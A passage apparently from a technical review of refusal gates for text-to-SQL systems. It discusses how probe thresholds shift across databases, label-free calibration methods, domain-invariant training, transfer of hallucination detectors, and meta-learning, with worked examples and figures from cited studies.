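For Qwen and Granite, Kamiński and colleagues traced the problem to the threshold. The gate refused 94% to 99% of the maths questions and none of the SQuAD questions, although half of each set was unanswerable. Yet within a dataset, the probe ranked questions better than chance in 7 of the 8 combinations of model and dataset. A ranking can beat chance and still be poor, so some of the gate's errors must also come from the ranking.

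Changing the threshold for all the datasets together didn't fix the gate. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 on Qwen cut false refusals from 64% to 48%, but the overall score reached only 0.603, below the prompt's score. Granite's best score at any threshold was 0.549. The maths questions needed a higher threshold and the SQuAD questions a lower one, so no single threshold suited both.

Kamiński and colleagues calibrated the gate's scores with Platt scaling, which fits a curve σ(*As* + *B*) to turn a raw score *s* into a probability. They had to choose *A* and *B* on the training domains, so the probabilities can be wrong on a new database. In the worked example, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the correct source curve is σ(2*s* − 2). On the target with higher scores, the average answerable question scores 1.5, which the curve converts to a 73% chance of being unanswerable,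 when the true chance is 12%. Chow's rule for deciding when to refuse would then use the wrong probability.

### Two unknowns and one unlabelled log

A team with only an unlabelled log of users' questions can score every question with the gate and look for a sensible threshold in the scores. But it doesn't know how far the scores have moved or what share of the questions is unanswerable.

The share of unanswerable questions changes the best threshold even when the scores haven't moved. With the source scores from the worked example and the hospital competition's penalty of ten, the best threshold is −0.20 if half the questions are unanswerable, 0.49 if a fifth are, and 1.27 if one in twenty are. The first and last differ by about 1.5, as large as the score shift in the example.

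A threshold tuned for F1 depends on the share of unanswerable questions in the source data. If that share is π, refusing everything gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.80 when π is two-thirds. In *DECK* (2026), a hallucination-classification study, no other threshold beat flagging everything in six test conditions where about two-thirds or more of the cases were positive. A team that tuned its gate on such data and then deployed it on a database where most questions are answerable would be using a threshold that refuses everything.

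The table shows several label-free methods applied to one case, in which a fifth of the target questions are unanswerable and every score is 1.5 higher than on the source. The results assume a very large log and, for methods that weight the two kinds of error, equal weights.

| Method | Answerable questions refused | Unanswerable questions let through |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the source threshold | 69% | 0.6% |
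| Refuse the highest-scoring half | 39% | 4% |
| Refuse the highest-scoring fifth | 7% | 29% |
| Fit two normal curves correctly | 5% | 38% |
| Fit them with the two shares swapped | 81% | 0.2% |
| Estimate the share from the refusal rate | 93% | Under 0.1% |

The simplest method sets the threshold at a quantile of the scores, so that the gate refuses a fixed share of the log, starting with the highest scores. A uniform shift in the scores doesn't change which questions are refused, because their ranking stays the same. This assumes that the chosen share matches the share of unanswerable questions. If the team copies a share of one half from the source and the true share is one in twenty, the gate must refuse at least 47% of answerable questions, even with a perfect ranking. In general, refusing a share *q* when only a share π is unanswerable blocks at least (*q* − π)/(1 − π) of the answerable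 questions. If *q* is smaller than π, at least (π − *q*)/π of the unanswerable questions get through.

A variant that doesn't require knowing the share sets the threshold so that only 5% of questions known to be fine score above it. If those questions come from the target, they are labelled data. If they come from elsewhere, the shift returns. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found this with probes for malicious prompts in *Beyond AUROC*. They set a linear probe's threshold on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, aiming for 5% false alarms. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, the rate was 12% to 26% across four models, while chance alone could have raised it to about 9%.

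Part of the gap arose because the probe's training data also included Dolly prompts, which tended to get lower scores. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, detector thresholds transferred better between two collections of real-user prompts than from Dolly to either one. Questions from another live database are therefore probably a better starting point for setting a threshold than benchmark questions, though even the two real-user collections didn't match exactly.

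**Mixture fitting** treats the log's scores as a blend of two bell curves, one for each class, and estimates the centre, width and share of each. In principle, this recovers both unknowns at once. It assumes that the scores do form two bell curves and that the curve with the higher centre contains the unanswerable questions.

The two curves are hard to find in the worked example because two equally common normal classes with averages two standard deviations apart blend into a single peak, even though their AUROC is 0.92. The fit then depends on small details of the peak's shape. A log with 20% unanswerable questions and scores shifted up by 1.5 has the same mean and spread as one with 80% unanswerable questions and scores shifted up by 0.3. Only the direction of the longer tail distinguishes them, and real scores won't be perfectly normal. If unanswerable questions are very rare, the fit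 may match the second curve to a different group, such as the questions about one unusual topic.

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, fitted such mixtures to models' uncertainty after the models had written SQL. A refusal probe would act earlier. Their second curve also represented incorrect queries, not only unanswerable questions. On databases absent from training, their figures imply that rejecting the uncertain queries cut the share of questions with a correct answer from 63–77% to 19–42% across five models. On hospital records, where the database was the same as in training, the share fell from 54–71% to 24–65%.

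The comparison suggests that mixtures are less reliable on new databases, but it is rough because Somov and Tutubalina define the rejection rate in two different ways and the test on new databases contained no unanswerable questions. The scores of correct and incorrect queries may also have overlapped more in that test.

**Label-shift estimation.** Here the assumption is that each class's scores look the same on both databases and only the share of unanswerable questions has changed. The refusal rate then reveals the share. The source gate refuses 84% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones, so if it refuses *r* of the log,

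```
share unanswerable = (r − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16)
```

This works if the scores haven't changed. A refusal rate of 29.5% gives a share of 20%, and the team can adjust its threshold accordingly.

If the scores have moved, the correction can make the gate worse. In the table's case, the gate refuses 75% of the log. The formula counts all the extra refusals as evidence of more unanswerable questions, so it estimates their share at 87% instead of 20%. The team therefore lowers its threshold from 1 to about 0.05, and false refusals rise from 69% to 93%. When scores shift down by 1.5, the estimated share is −13%, so the team can at least see that the assumption has failed. The method can also fail if the kinds of unanswerable question change, since questions about missing columns may score differently from questions with ambiguous terms.

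**Conformal methods** use labelled calibration questions to choose a threshold with a guarantee, for example that the system will give a wrong answer to at most 10% of questions. The guarantee requires new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, which in practice means that both come from the same source. Without labels from the target database, the calibration questions have to come from somewhere else, and the guarantee then no longer covers the target.

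The limit on wrong answers can fail on a new database simply because the share of unanswerable questions is different. Suppose the limit is 5% and the only wrong answers come from unanswerable questions. If a fifth of the calibration questions are unanswerable and the gate misses 16% of them, it gives wrong answers to 3.2% of all questions. If half the target questions are unanswerable, that rises to about 8%, even though the scores have not shifted. Guaranteeing a maximum miss rate among unanswerable questions would remove the dependence on their share. However, scores could still shift between databases, and calibrating on the target would require a labelled set of its unanswerable questions.

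Conformal guarantees can fail in text-to-SQL even when the database stays the same. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 queries for each question, ran them, and answered only if enough of them returned the same result. They chose the cut-off on half of a benchmark, aiming for at most 10% wrong answers, and tested it on the other half. Two SQL experts, judging the answers without seeing the automatic labels, found error rates of 20.0% and 17.2% for the two models they checked.

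The automatic labels were the weak point because they counted a query as correct if it returned the same table as the benchmark's reference query on one database, and a query with a different meaning can do that too. Liu and colleagues also show that a stricter check, comparing results on several databases, accepted some queries the experts rejected and rejected some they accepted. A team that calibrates its gate on labelled benchmark questions would inherit similar labelling errors, as well as any shift in the scores.

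## Domain-invariant representation learning

A developer could also try to prevent these shifts by training the probe so that its features look alike on every database. Ren and colleagues mention this approach, called domain-invariant representation learning, as future work but don't test it. The aim is to keep the features that predict answerability in every source database and discard those that reveal which database a question came from.

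Pooled training, which combines the labelled questions from several databases, already removes some shortcuts. In the earlier example, questions about length of stay were unanswerable at hospital A and answerable at hospital B. A probe trained on both hospitals can't predict the label from the topic, so it has to use the mismatch between question and schema. Pooled training helps less when a shortcut predicts the same label in every source database, and invariance methods are meant for that case.

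### The target-error bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out when a classifier trained on one domain should do well on another. Their bound applies to every gate in a chosen family, such as all linear probes:

```
target error ≤ source error + ½·D + λ
```

Error is the share of questions the gate gets wrong, counting false and missed refusals equally. A developer can measure the source error on labelled questions from the training database.

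The divergence *D* measures how much the two databases differ for this family of gates. Any two gates disagree on some share of the source questions and some share of the target questions. *D* is twice the largest difference between those two shares across all pairs of gates.

λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single gate in the family can achieve. It is large when the databases' owners label the same questions differently. For the two hospitals in the earlier example that disagreed about 10% of questions, λ is at least 0.1. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of moving a spam filter to a new user, which should work if users mostly agree on what spam is.

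Estimating λ requires target labels, but a developer can estimate *D* from unlabelled questions by training a domain classifier to tell source questions from target questions. If the classifier mislabels a share *e* of the questions in two equal-sized samples, one from each domain, the estimate of *D* is 2(1 − 2*e*), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. To match the bound exactly, the classifier has to come from the family of possible disagreements between two gates.

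A refusal probe's prompt contains the schema, so a flexible classifier could almost always identify the database. Half of *D* would then be close to 1, and the bound would allow any target error.

The full bound also has a term for sampling error. For a linear gate on TRGE's 512 pooled features, at 95% confidence, this term is about 4 with 10,000 unlabelled questions from each database and still about 0.5 with a million from each. The bound therefore can't certify a real gate, but it does explain why making features more alike might help, since that reduces *D*.

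Reducing *D* can also raise λ. Suppose half the questions at each hospital are about length of stay, the other half are about visits per ward, and the probe keeps only the topic. The topic has the same distribution at both hospitals, so *D* is zero. A gate that refuses length-of-stay questions makes no errors at hospital A, but it gets every question wrong at hospital B, and λ is 1. If the probe had kept only the mismatch, *D* and the source error would also be zero, but the gate would make no errors at hospital B. The developer can't tell from unlabelled questions which feature the probe has kept.

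*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows that matched features and a low source error aren't enough to ensure a low target error. It gives a counterexample in which the features of each class change between the domains.

### Three training objectives

Ganin and colleagues (2016), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, made the domain classifier part of training. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers *r*. One classifier, or "head", predicts the label from *r*, and another predicts the domain. For a refusal probe, the two parts would have opposing goals:

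```
domain head:               minimise L_domain
encoder and answer head:   minimise L_answer − α·L_domain
```

*L_answer* and *L_domain* are the two heads' losses, and α sets how much invariance matters. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain head passes *r* forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back by −α. The same training step therefore trains the domain head to recognise the database and the encoder to make that harder.

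Covariance matching is simpler because it needs no second classifier. Sun and Saenko's *Deep CORAL* (2016) adds a penalty for differences in how the features vary together:

```
L_answer + α · ‖C_source − C_target‖² / (4k²)
```

Each *C* is the covariance matrix of *r* in one domain, *k* is the length of *r*, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. With TRGE's 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, so estimates from a few hundred questions would be very noisy. This penalty also doesn't account for averages. If every score on a new database is 1.5 higher, as in the earlier threshold example, the covariances don't change and the threshold stays wrong. Some versions of the penalty match the averages too.

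In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky and colleagues instead look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. An example adapted from their coloured-digit experiment shows how this differs from pooled training. Suppose a probe can use the mismatch, read from the hidden states, to classify 75% of questions correctly in any database. Using the topic, it can classify 90% correctly in one source database, 80% in another, and only 10% in the new one. Half the questions in each database are unanswerable, and the two cues' errors are independent.

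A gate trained on the pooled data follows the topic whenever the cues disagree, because the topic is right 85% of the time on average. It is 85% accurate in training and 10% accurate on the new database. A gate that used only the mismatch would be 75% accurate on all three databases.

Invariant risk minimisation detects the problem from the two source databases. A score based on the topic and fitted to the pooled data claims 85% confidence, which is too low for one database and too high for the other. The method penalises this inconsistency:

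```
sum over source databases:  L + α · (slope of L)²
```

The slope shows how the loss in that database would change if every score were multiplied by a number slightly above 1. It is −0.09 in one database and +0.09 in the other for the topic, and zero in both for the mismatch. Pooled training selects the topic because it gives a lower average loss (0.42 against 0.56), but with a large enough α, training selects the mismatch instead. The method can't help if the topic is equally reliable in both source databases, because its slopes are then also zero.

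In this example, adversarial training and covariance matching would keep the topic feature. Half the questions in each source database have it, so it doesn't help a domain classifier.

| Method | What it makes alike | Smallest set of labelled databases | Use of an unlabelled target log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The whole distribution of features | One with a target log, two without | Optional |
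| Covariance matching | How pairs of features vary together | One with a target log, two without | Optional |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The best classifier for the features | Two | None |

On the first day of a deployment, a developer has no log of users' questions, so they can train with any of these methods only on the source databases. They have to hope that features that are stable across those databases are also stable on the new one.

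### Adding a domain classifier to TRGE

The natural place for a domain head is the pooled vector *r*, which TRGE already uses to compute its score. Because the language model is frozen, training can change only what TRGE extracts from the hidden states, not the states themselves. The encoder's four attention layers come before pooling, so TRGE could in principle compare the question with the column names and then drop the names.

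With ten labelled source databases and a log from the target, training would go as follows.

1. Run every question through the frozen language model with its own schema, and store the hidden states from one layer.
2. Pass a mixed batch from all eleven databases through TRGE to get one vector *r* per question.
3. Compute the answerability loss on the labelled source questions only.
4. Have the domain head predict which of the eleven databases each *r* came from, and compute its loss on the whole batch.
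5. Update both heads and TRGE, with the domain head's signal reversed before it reaches TRGE.

In live use, the developer removes the domain head, and the gate runs exactly as before.

Because TRGE averages over all the tokens, including the schema's, the database will be very easy to identify from *r* at the start of training, so the encoder has a lot of database-specific information to remove. Averaging only the tokens from the question onwards would reduce this information, though those tokens also carry some information about the schema.

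Chance-level accuracy from the domain head doesn't prove invariance, because the encoder may have learned features that defeat only that classifier. After training, the developer should freeze TRGE and fit a new, larger domain classifier on *r*. If the new classifier can tell the databases apart, *r* still contains information about them.

Choosing α is also hard without target labels. If α is too small, it changes nothing, and if it is too large, it removes the answerability signal along with the information that identifies the database. The developer can hold out one source database to choose α, but needs to hold out a second one to measure the result fairly.

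### Matched features and unequal refusal rates

Databases differ in the share of their questions that are unanswerable, and perfectly matched features can't reflect this difference. Suppose half of database A's questions are unanswerable and a tenth of database B's. If *r* has exactly the same distribution on both, a gate with the same threshold for both refuses the same share *q* of questions on each.

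On database A, the gate errs on at least |*q* − 0.5| of the questions, because any excess or shortfall in refusals relative to the true share must come from mistakes. On database B, it errs on at least |*q* − 0.1|. The two error rates add up to at least 0.4 for any *q*.

| Share refused on both | Errors on A | Errors on B | Best possible hospital score, A | Best possible hospital score, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
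| 50% | At least 0% | At least 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 30% | At least 20% | At least 20% | −120% | 80% |
| 10% | At least 40% | At least 0% | −340% | 100% |

The last two columns use the hospital competition's scoring. Refusing too much on B leaves answerable questions unanswered, but refusing too little on A scores far below the 50% that refusing everything would get.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* proves a lower limit on the joint error of any method that learns invariant features when the shares differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) restates the result and notes that closer alignment raises this limit. If the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two label distributions, a standard measure of how much they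 differ. For shares of 50% and 10%, the limit is between 0.05 and 0.07, depending on the base of the logarithm. The simple count above gives a much higher limit here, but the theorem also covers features that match only approximately.

A separate threshold for each database would avoid the limit of 0.4, because the gate could then refuse a different share of questions in each. But the developer would have to know what share of the new database's questions are unanswerable. Perfect matching makes that share harder to estimate, because it removes any sign of it from the scores.

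A better approach is to match the features within each class, so that unanswerable questions look alike on every database and answerable ones do too, even if the proportions differ. The gate from the earlier threshold example refuses 84% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones. If it did the same on both databases, it would refuse 50% of A's questions and 23% of B's. Its two error rates would add up to 0.32, below the minimum for a gate with perfectly matched features.

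Matching representations within each class requires labels, which the source databases have but a new database doesn't. A developer could use the probe's predictions as pseudo-labels for the new database's questions, but the probe may be wrong there. Estimating the share of those questions that are unanswerable also fails when the probe is wrong, as the earlier example of shifted scores showed.

The problem is easier to manage across the source databases alone. The developer can match representations within each class, or resample the labelled questions so that every source has the same share of unanswerable ones. But if one database's unanswerable questions mostly ask for a missing column and another's are mostly ambiguous, matching the whole class forces two different kinds of question to have similar representations. The developer might then need to match separately for each reason a question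 is unanswerable, which requires more detailed labels.

### The pooled baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven multi-domain image datasets, and compared methods on it using the same model and tuning effort for each. No method tested, including the three above, beat pooled training by more than about one point.

Later tests used more realistic changes, such as images from new hospitals and product reviews by new people. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found no consistent benefit from covariance matching or invariant risk minimisation. An extension published the following year added unlabelled data, but invariance methods still had only limited success.

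These results are historical background, not evidence about refusal probes, because most come from training whole networks, whereas a refusal probe reads a frozen language model that has already seen a huge range of text. They still make pooled TRGE training the right baseline, and Ren and colleagues' joint training on six enterprise domains already provides a method for it.

### Aligning two sets of hidden states

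The nearest tests on hidden states come from hallucination detection, where the label records whether the model's answer is wrong. Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) come closest to domain-invariant learning in *TruthPrInt*, which studies models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Their detector is a small network that reads the hidden state just before each object word. For one model, MiniGPT-4, they collected 2,716 hallucinated and 2,716 truthful examples, using 80% to train the detector and the rest for validation.

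To transfer the detector, they align the training and test domains without any test labels:

1. Centre each domain's hidden states on their own average and scale them to the same length.
2. Find the 64 directions along which each domain's states vary most.
3. Rotate and stretch the test domain's directions to bring them close to the training domain's directions.
4. Train the detector on the training states in this smaller space, then apply it to the test states.

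The test was demanding because Duan and colleagues changed the model and the image collection at the same time and kept the threshold from the training domain. The unaligned detector transferred poorly. Alarms from the aligned detector were far more reliable, though Duan and colleagues show this as curves and not as a summary score.

As part of a full system, a detector trained on MiniGPT-4 helped cut the share of captions with hallucinated objects from 12.0% to 6.2% for Qwen2-VL and from 13.2% to 3.2% for InternVL-2.5. These figures also depend on how the system rewrites captions that the detector flags, so they don't isolate the benefit of alignment.

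The detector is also selective by design. On its training domain, it caught just under 20% of hallucinated objects when it falsely flagged 1% of truthful ones. A database gate would usually need to catch far more.

A team with a log of target questions could apply the same alignment to hidden states from the prompt, so the gate could still act before any SQL is generated. One likely problem is that centring removes both a uniform shift in scores and the part of the average that reflects the share of unanswerable questions. Suppose the source and target have the normal score distributions from the earlier example, but half the source questions are unanswerable and only a fifth of the target questions are. After centring, the source threshold would refuse 34% of the target's answerable questions and miss 5% of its unanswerable ones. That is much better than refusing 69% of answerable questions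 after an uncorrected shift of 1.5, but worse than on the source, where both error rates are 16%.

The choice of directions may be the bigger problem. The directions with the most variation don't necessarily preserve the hallucination signal, although Duan and colleagues argue that they do. For example, Du and Hu's direction for impossible questions worked well even though they had removed the 100 directions with the most variation. If database questions behave similarly, keeping only the top 64 directions could preserve the topic but discard much of the answerability signal.

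### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, remove domain information with a fixed calculation instead of learning to do so. They take the hidden state at the end of the question, *h_Q*, and the one at the end of the model's answer, *h_A*. They then subtract the part of *h_A* that points in the same direction as *h_Q*:

```
v = h_A − (h_A·h_Q / ‖h_Q‖²) h_Q
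```

If *h_Q* is (1, 0) and *h_A* is (3, 2), removing the part of *h_A* that lies along *h_Q* leaves (0, 2). The idea is that the question's direction carries much of the topic, and what remains shows how the answer departs from it. Yao and colleagues then pick the layers and features that best separate correct from wrong answers in the training data, and train a small network on them.

The training data was a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, with no data from BioASQ, the set of biomedical questions used for testing. The baselines included SAPLMA, a probe that reads only the last token's hidden state. The scores are AUROC on BioASQ, in per cent.

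| Model | SAPLMA trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA transferred | Projection trained on BioASQ | Projection transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 75.7 | 59.2 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 79.2 | 56.8 | 77.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7 | 55.3 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.2 | 63.6 | 80.0 | 77.5 |

SAPLMA lost 16 to 26 points when transferred, while the projection method lost about 2. Yao and colleagues claim a lead of up to 21 points over the best baseline that reads hidden states, but that is the lead over SAPLMA, and another baseline did better than SAPLMA on that model. The largest lead over the best such baseline is 18.9 points.

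The projection explains only part of this lead. On Qwen3-14B, a version that kept the selection of layers and features but used the whole of *h_A* scored 66.1, which is 11 points above SAPLMA. Adding the projection raised the score by another 11 points. On the 30B model, the corresponding gains were 9 and 5 points. The projected features still contain some information about the domain. On Qwen3-14B, a measure of how closely the features track whether a question came from BioASQ fell from 0.207 to 0.114.

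The full method needs an answer, so it can't stop a query from being written. Yao and colleagues also tested a version that used only the question's hidden state, which a gate could run before generation. Its AUROC was 71.1 and 73.0 on the two Qwen models, about 5 points below the full method. That is still modest, and the task was to predict whether the model would answer correctly, not whether an answer exists.

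A similar calculation might work for schemas. The hidden state at the end of the schema is the same for every question about that database, so a developer could subtract its direction from the later hidden states before training or using the probe. This would need no labels or log of questions, but it could also remove information that the probe needs to detect a missing column. The developer would therefore need to test it on minimal pairs that differ by one column.

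### Choosing a different signal

Two other studies look for a signal that depends less on the subject of the question. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) measures how the model updates its hidden state at each layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, while the feed-forward network adds information stored in the model's weights. The ICR score compares the direction of the update with the tokens that attention focused on. A low score suggests attention drove the update, and a high score suggests the feed-forward network did.

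The score averages over tokens to give one number per layer, so the classifier takes a few dozen inputs instead of thousands, which leaves much less room for topic features. When the team trained on one of four question-answering datasets and tested on another, AUROC stayed at 0.66 or above. The average drop was 8.6%, slightly less than the 10.2% for SAPLMA and 11.7% for a probe that predicts semantic entropy.

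SpikeScore, which Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, watches a conversation instead of a single hidden state. After the model answers, a fixed set of follow-up prompts keeps the conversation going until there are 20 answers. A SAPLMA probe scores each answer, and SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in the sequence:

```
largest value of |S(k+1) − 2·S(k) + S(k−1)|
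```

Scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give |0.3 − 1.8 + 0.2| = 1.3, while a steady rise from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.7 gives zero. Wrong first answers tend to produce larger values because the model contradicts itself later. If the probe's scores on a new dataset are too high or too low by the same amount at every turn, this measure doesn't change.

Deng and colleagues used six datasets covering trivia, common sense, reading and maths. They trained each method on one dataset and tested it on the other five. The table gives AUROC averaged over the six choices of training set.

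| Model | SAPLMA | Best method with no trained detector | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore clearly beat ICR Probe on the two larger models and nearly tied with it on Llama-3.2-3B. The more important result for a refusal gate may be that SAPLMA did worse than methods that used no labels, which means a trained probe can lose more from a change of domain than it gained from training.

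ICR Probe led SAPLMA by about 17 points here, far more than Zhang, Hu and colleagues' original results suggest. The wider range of tasks may explain the difference, since the original paper used only question-answering datasets.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions on the averages and spreads of the scores, a wrong answer has a higher SpikeScore than a correct one at least 77.5% of the time. They checked these conditions on the same six benchmarks, but a new database might not meet them, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that rate there.

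| Method | How it seeks transfer | Data from the target | Can it gate before generation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Aligns two domains | Unlabelled hidden states | Not as tested, but the alignment could use prompt states |
| Yao and colleagues | Fixed projection | None | Only the weaker question-only version |
| ICR Probe | Different signal | None | No, as tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Different signal | None | No, it needs 20 answers |

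Of these methods, only *TruthPrInt* adapts one domain's features to another's. The others have no training objective that rewards invariance, so their results provide little evidence about whether adversarial training or covariance matching would help a refusal probe. Those results do suggest that the choice of input matters a great deal.

None of the four studies involves a database, but text-to-SQL researchers could run the missing comparison on existing data. AMBROSIA's databases cover 16 domains, which would allow a leave-one-domain-out test of ambiguous questions. Researchers could train TRGE on 15 domains using pooled training, a domain head, or matching within each class, and test each version on the remaining domain. They would need to keep the training questions and tuning effort the same for all three, and vary the share of unanswerable questions in the held-out domain. If the argument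 about refusal rates is right, a domain head that uses unlabelled questions from the held-out domain should do worse as the share of unanswerable questions there moves further from the share in training.

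## Meta-learning across many databases

Domain-invariant training makes features similar across the source databases, but this doesn't guarantee that the gate will work on a new one. Meta-learning, the other approach Ren and colleagues name for future work, simulates the move to a new database during training. It splits the training data into many small tasks, here one per database, and adjusts the probe until it does well on databases it hasn't just trained on. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two nested loops. The inner loop fits a model to the examples of one task, and the outer loop uses the results from all the tasks to improve how the inner loop learns.

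Some meta-learning methods train a probe to adapt quickly to a new database from a few labelled questions. Others train it to work there without any labels, as data-free deployment requires.

### Adapting to a new database with a few labels

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights that a few training steps can turn into a good probe for any one database. It splits each training database's labelled questions into a support set, used for adapting, and a query set, used for checking the result:

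```
adapt to database i:   θ_i = θ − α · (gradient of L_support at θ)
choose θ:              minimise the sum over databases of L_query(θ_i)
```

Here θ is the starting weights, *L* is the loss on the named set, and α is the step size. The gradient lists how the loss would change with each weight. On a new database, the developer labels a few questions and uses them to take the same kind of small step from θ.

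Prototypical networks adapt to a new database without further training. An encoder turns each question into a vector, and the developer averages the vectors of the labelled answerable questions and, separately, those of the unanswerable ones. A new question gets the label of the closer average. Training the encoder on many databases beforehand makes this work with few labelled examples.

This kind of adaptation can correct a shift in scores. In the earlier threshold example, a new database raised every score by 1.5, and the source threshold refused 69% of answerable questions. Both class averages rose by the same amount, so the midpoint between them is the correct new threshold. With five labelled questions of each kind, the estimated midpoint is typically off by about 0.32. That error changes the two error rates from 16% each to roughly 9% and 25%, still far better than keeping the source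 threshold.

That calculation uses a single score, but TRGE's pooled vector has 512 entries. If each entry varied independently and as much as the useful score, the noise in averages of five questions would cut AUROC from 0.92 to about 0.58. Meta-training would have to remove most of this variation.

A developer can avoid the problem without meta-learning by keeping the source probe's score and using the ten labels only to move the threshold. In Lavi and colleagues' reading-comprehension tests, the threshold accounted for about 70% of the loss on unseen datasets, so a few-shot method for refusal has to outperform threshold adjustment, which is much simpler.

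### A training episode with no target labels

*Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) proposed meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which builds on MAML but uses no examples from the target domain, labelled or unlabelled. The survey *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (2024) also distinguishes MLDG from MAML on the grounds that MAML uses a few target examples.

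Suppose a team has 100 labelled databases. One training episode for a refusal probe would go as follows.

1. Draw eight databases as pretend sources and four others as pretend targets.
2. Take a batch of labelled questions from each group, with the hidden states that the frozen language model produced for them.
3. Compute the probe's loss *F* on the pretend sources at its current weights θ, and the gradient *F′*.
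4. Take a trial step to new weights θ′ = θ − α·*F′*(θ), but keep a copy of θ.
5. Compute the loss *G* on the pretend targets at the trial weights θ′.
6. Change θ to reduce *F*(θ) + β·*G*(θ′), discard θ′, and draw new databases.

After thousands of episodes, the developer puts the final θ into the gate and doesn't adapt it further. The number β sets how much the pretend targets count, so the full objective is:

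```
minimise over θ:   F(θ) + β · G(θ − α·F′(θ))
```

*G* is the cross-entropy loss, so it rises when the scores on a pretend target are too high or too low overall, even if their ranking is perfect. MLDG therefore trains against threshold shifts as well as ranking errors, provided that the source databases differ from one another in the way the new one will differ from them.

Li and colleagues explain what the objective favours by approximating it for a small step α:

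```
F(θ) + β·G(θ) − α·β · (F′(θ) · G′(θ))
```

The first two terms are ordinary pooled training. The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. This sum is large when the same changes to the probe reduce the loss on both groups of databases, and negative when a change that reduces the loss on one group increases it on the other. MLDG thus favours weights at which the same changes improve the probe on both groups.

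This agreement can filter out a shortcut that works in only one database. If topic words predict the label in only one of ten source databases, their part of the product is zero for every pair of databases. The mismatch between question and schema helps predict the label in every database, so its part is always positive.

However, MLDG does not remove a shortcut that all the sources share. In the earlier example for invariant risk minimisation, the topic was right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the new database. The mismatch was right 75% of the time in both sources. If both cues take the values 1 and −1 and the probe starts with zero weights, the gradients for the topic weight have sizes of 0.40 and 0.30 in the two sources, and their product is 0.12. For the mismatch, both are 0.25 and the product is 0.06. Early in training, MLDG would favour the topic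 twice as strongly as the mismatch, and the probe would still fail on the new database.

The original results on images were modest. Li and colleagues trained classifiers on three of four styles (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. Average accuracy was 67.2% with pooled training and 70.0% with MLDG. Setting α to zero, which removes the trial step, gave 67.9%, so most of the gain came from that step. Applying MLDG only to the network's last layers gave 68.9%. This version is the closest to a refusal probe, which can't change the language model beneath it.

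Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included MLDG in their later DomainBed comparison, where no method beat pooled training by more than about a point. But DomainBed's image datasets had few domains each. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), another survey, judges that meta-learning does well when there are very many domains, and some text-to-SQL benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of databases.

### A precedent in text-to-SQL parsing

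In *Meta-Learning for Domain Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Wang, Lapata and Titov (2020) used the MLDG objective to train a text-to-SQL parser for unseen databases. At each step they drew two separate groups of databases from Spider, a benchmark that covers many subjects, and took twelve questions from each. They made a trial update to the parser on one group and used the loss on the other to measure whether that update helped. They also tested the method on Chinese Spider, which has the same databases but Chinese questions. The table gives the percentage of generated queries on unseen databases that matched the reference query, averaged over three runs.

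| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning, first-order version | Meta-learning, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 55.6 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Spider, parser without word-matching features | 38.2 | 41.8 | 43.5 |
| Chinese Spider | 29.7 | 32.5 | 34.3 |

The full version must calculate how a change in θ would alter the trial step, which requires second derivatives. The first-order version ignores that effect and trains twice as fast, but it gained only about half to two-thirds as much. The full version should be practical for a refusal probe, because a team can compute the frozen language model's hidden states once and then train only the 19-million-parameter probe.

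Meta-learning recovered only about 2 of the 22 percentage points that the parser lost on new databases. The best ordinary parser scored 78.2% on databases seen in training and 56.4% on unseen ones, and meta-learning raised the second score to 58.5%. The comparison between seen and unseen databases is rough because the two tests used different questions.

Wang and colleagues also froze the parser's internal representations and trained a classifier on them to predict which columns the correct query would use. On unseen databases, the classifier's F1 was 70.2 with the ordinary parser and 72.1 with the meta-learned one, and on Chinese Spider it rose from 61.0 to 63.9. Refusal probing is a related problem, since a question that needs a column the schema lacks should match no column well. But Wang and colleagues could change the whole parser during meta-learning, whereas a probe can only use what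 the language model already represents.

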